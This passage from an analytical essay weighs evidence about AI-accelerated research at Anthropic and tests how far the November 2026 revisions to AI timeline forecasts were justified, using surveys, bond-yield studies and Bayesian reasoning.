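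Those figures explain only part of METR's result. Multiplying 1.24 by 1.11 gives about 1.4, against METR's 1.9. The rest would have to come from other causes or measurement error, although 1.4 is within the range METR considers plausible. Tadepalli also expects that AI helps somewhat more than OpenAI's survey implies. And if Anthropic bought more experimental computing because AI had made its researchers more productive, some of that growth is also due to AI. The distinction between AI's help and added computing still matters for forecasts, because a company can't keep increasing its computing above trend forever.

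Tadepalli's last piece of evidence is that Google DeepMind's newest Gemini models have caught up with the leaders on public benchmarks. If AI assistance were now decisive, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. He concedes that DeepMind may still trail on unreleased models, so this is fairly weak evidence about Anthropic.

### Forecasts that stayed years away

Metaculus medians moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, to August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. Part of such a shift can come from time passing without the event, even when there is no bad news about progress.

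In April and May, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, and the institute's superforecasters gave 2047. Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median probability for that was 80%. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would therefore see only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The survey's standard for AGI was also demanding, since AI had to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

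Both sets of forecasts were made before METR's report, so they aren't evidence that the public or the experts ignored it. They also account for the possibility that governments and companies slow development, whereas the AI Futures Project's forecasts since August have assumed that it goes as fast as is technically feasible. Suppose a forecaster gives 55% to an SAR by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown 30% likely. The overall probability is then 42%, so this forecaster could agree entirely with the project and still think an SAR by the end of 2027 less likely than not.

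A forecast's date depends as much on the milestone as on the condition attached to it. In February METR's Thomas Kwa described a simplified, eight-parameter version of the AI Futures model, which predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research in about 2032. Lifland's median for an SAR was about 2030 before METR's report. These two milestones are roughly comparable, but neither forecast helps much in predicting when AI will outperform doctors, lawyers and teachers. Someone could expect an SAR in 2028 and AGI, as the Institute defines it, in 2045 without contradiction.

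### Bond yields around model releases

Bond traders make forecasts too, although they don't state them as dates. In a standard economic model, the real interest rate is roughly:

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly risk that everyone dies, g is expected growth in consumption and γ measures how much less an extra dollar is worth to richer people. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die, so both expectations raise interest rates. With γ equal to 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 5% adds three percentage points to interest rates.

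Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested for such effects in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by examining US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. They found large movements, mostly in long-term bonds. On average, yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. The pattern appeared in ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds and in corporate bonds.

Andrews and Farboodi interpret the falls as a sign that investors lowered their expectations of growth, or their probability of extreme outcomes such as extinction or a world of plenty. Changes in uncertainty about growth don't seem to explain the falls. But a price moves only when news differs from what traders expected, so investors could have believed in fast AI progress throughout and found most of these releases slightly disappointing. Other economic news over those weeks may also have contributed,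 which is hard to rule out with so few releases.

The study is therefore modest evidence that traders didn't bring their dates forward after each release in those two years. It can't show whether they were right, and it doesn't cover 2026. A forecaster who wanted to check the November revisions against markets would need the same comparison for the days around METR's report.

### How well the revisions pass four tests

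A large revision is justified only by evidence that was improbable beforehand. METR's result was improbable under the August model, but much of it had become public by 4 November. Anthropic had already put the acceleration at 1.5 or more in September and then at 1.7, so a later estimate of 1.9 should not have surprised anyone who had followed those figures. METR's new contributions were its estimate of how much of the acceleration came from AI and its failure to find a major bottleneck. This mostly supports Mowshowitz. However, the AI Futures Project publishes updates only every few months, so part of its November revision may reflect an earlier change of mind.

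The evidence should also be independent of what the forecaster has already counted. The five simple methods mostly agree, but most of them depend on METR's report, Anthropic's benchmark scores or the opinions of Anthropic's staff. Kokotajlo had already used surveys of those staff in August. The new models aren't fully independent data points either. dprkay (2026) noticed in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of the internal models share dates with public ones, and concluded that they were probably different versions of the same underlying models. The commenter found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits METR's graph well. The analysis is amateur, but it doesn't require any redacted data.

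The revisions are weakest on verifiability. The figure of 1.7 comes from AI's 80% share, which outsiders can't check. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that other causes, such as hiring or a research breakthrough, may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. The public report omits most of the reasoning behind that conclusion. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the people most alarmed by the findings, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence, according to Mother Jones.

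The remaining test is whether the opposite finding would have moved the forecast as far the other way, after allowing for how likely each finding was. The AI Futures Project does reasonably well on this test, because in December 2025 it moved its forecast for the automation of coding years later when it came to expect less help from AI. Tadepalli nonetheless calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". One way to check is to see how people respond to OpenAI's report of 18 November, which found only a small increase in the company's rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that this finding should count against METR's conclusions, since OpenAI's models aren't far behind Anthropic's and its researchers also use agents heavily.

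Suppose a forecaster was 60% confident that AI had roughly doubled the pace at all the leading companies. Suppose also that OpenAI had a 70% chance of reporting a large acceleration if this was true, and a 20% chance if it wasn't. A large acceleration would have raised the forecaster's confidence to 84%, and the small one that OpenAI actually reported should lower it to 36%. Anyone who would have treated a doubling at OpenAI as confirmation should accept this equally large fall in confidence. The AI Futures Project published its new dates eight days before OpenAI's report, so the report could not have influenced them.

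The November revisions seem to have been in the right direction but somewhat too large. A forecaster with Lifland's earlier median of 2030 might have given 20% to an SAR by the end of 2027. Raising that to 50% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. A ratio of about 2.5 seems more reasonable for a partly expected, mostly uncheckable report about one company, and would raise the forecast to 38%. OpenAI's report should then lower it a little. The result is close to Mowshowitz's position and below the AI Futures Project's, but nearly twice the starting figure.

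In half of the filtered model's runs, an SAR appears by the end of February 2027. If no SAR exists by then, the authors will have to discard those runs too.
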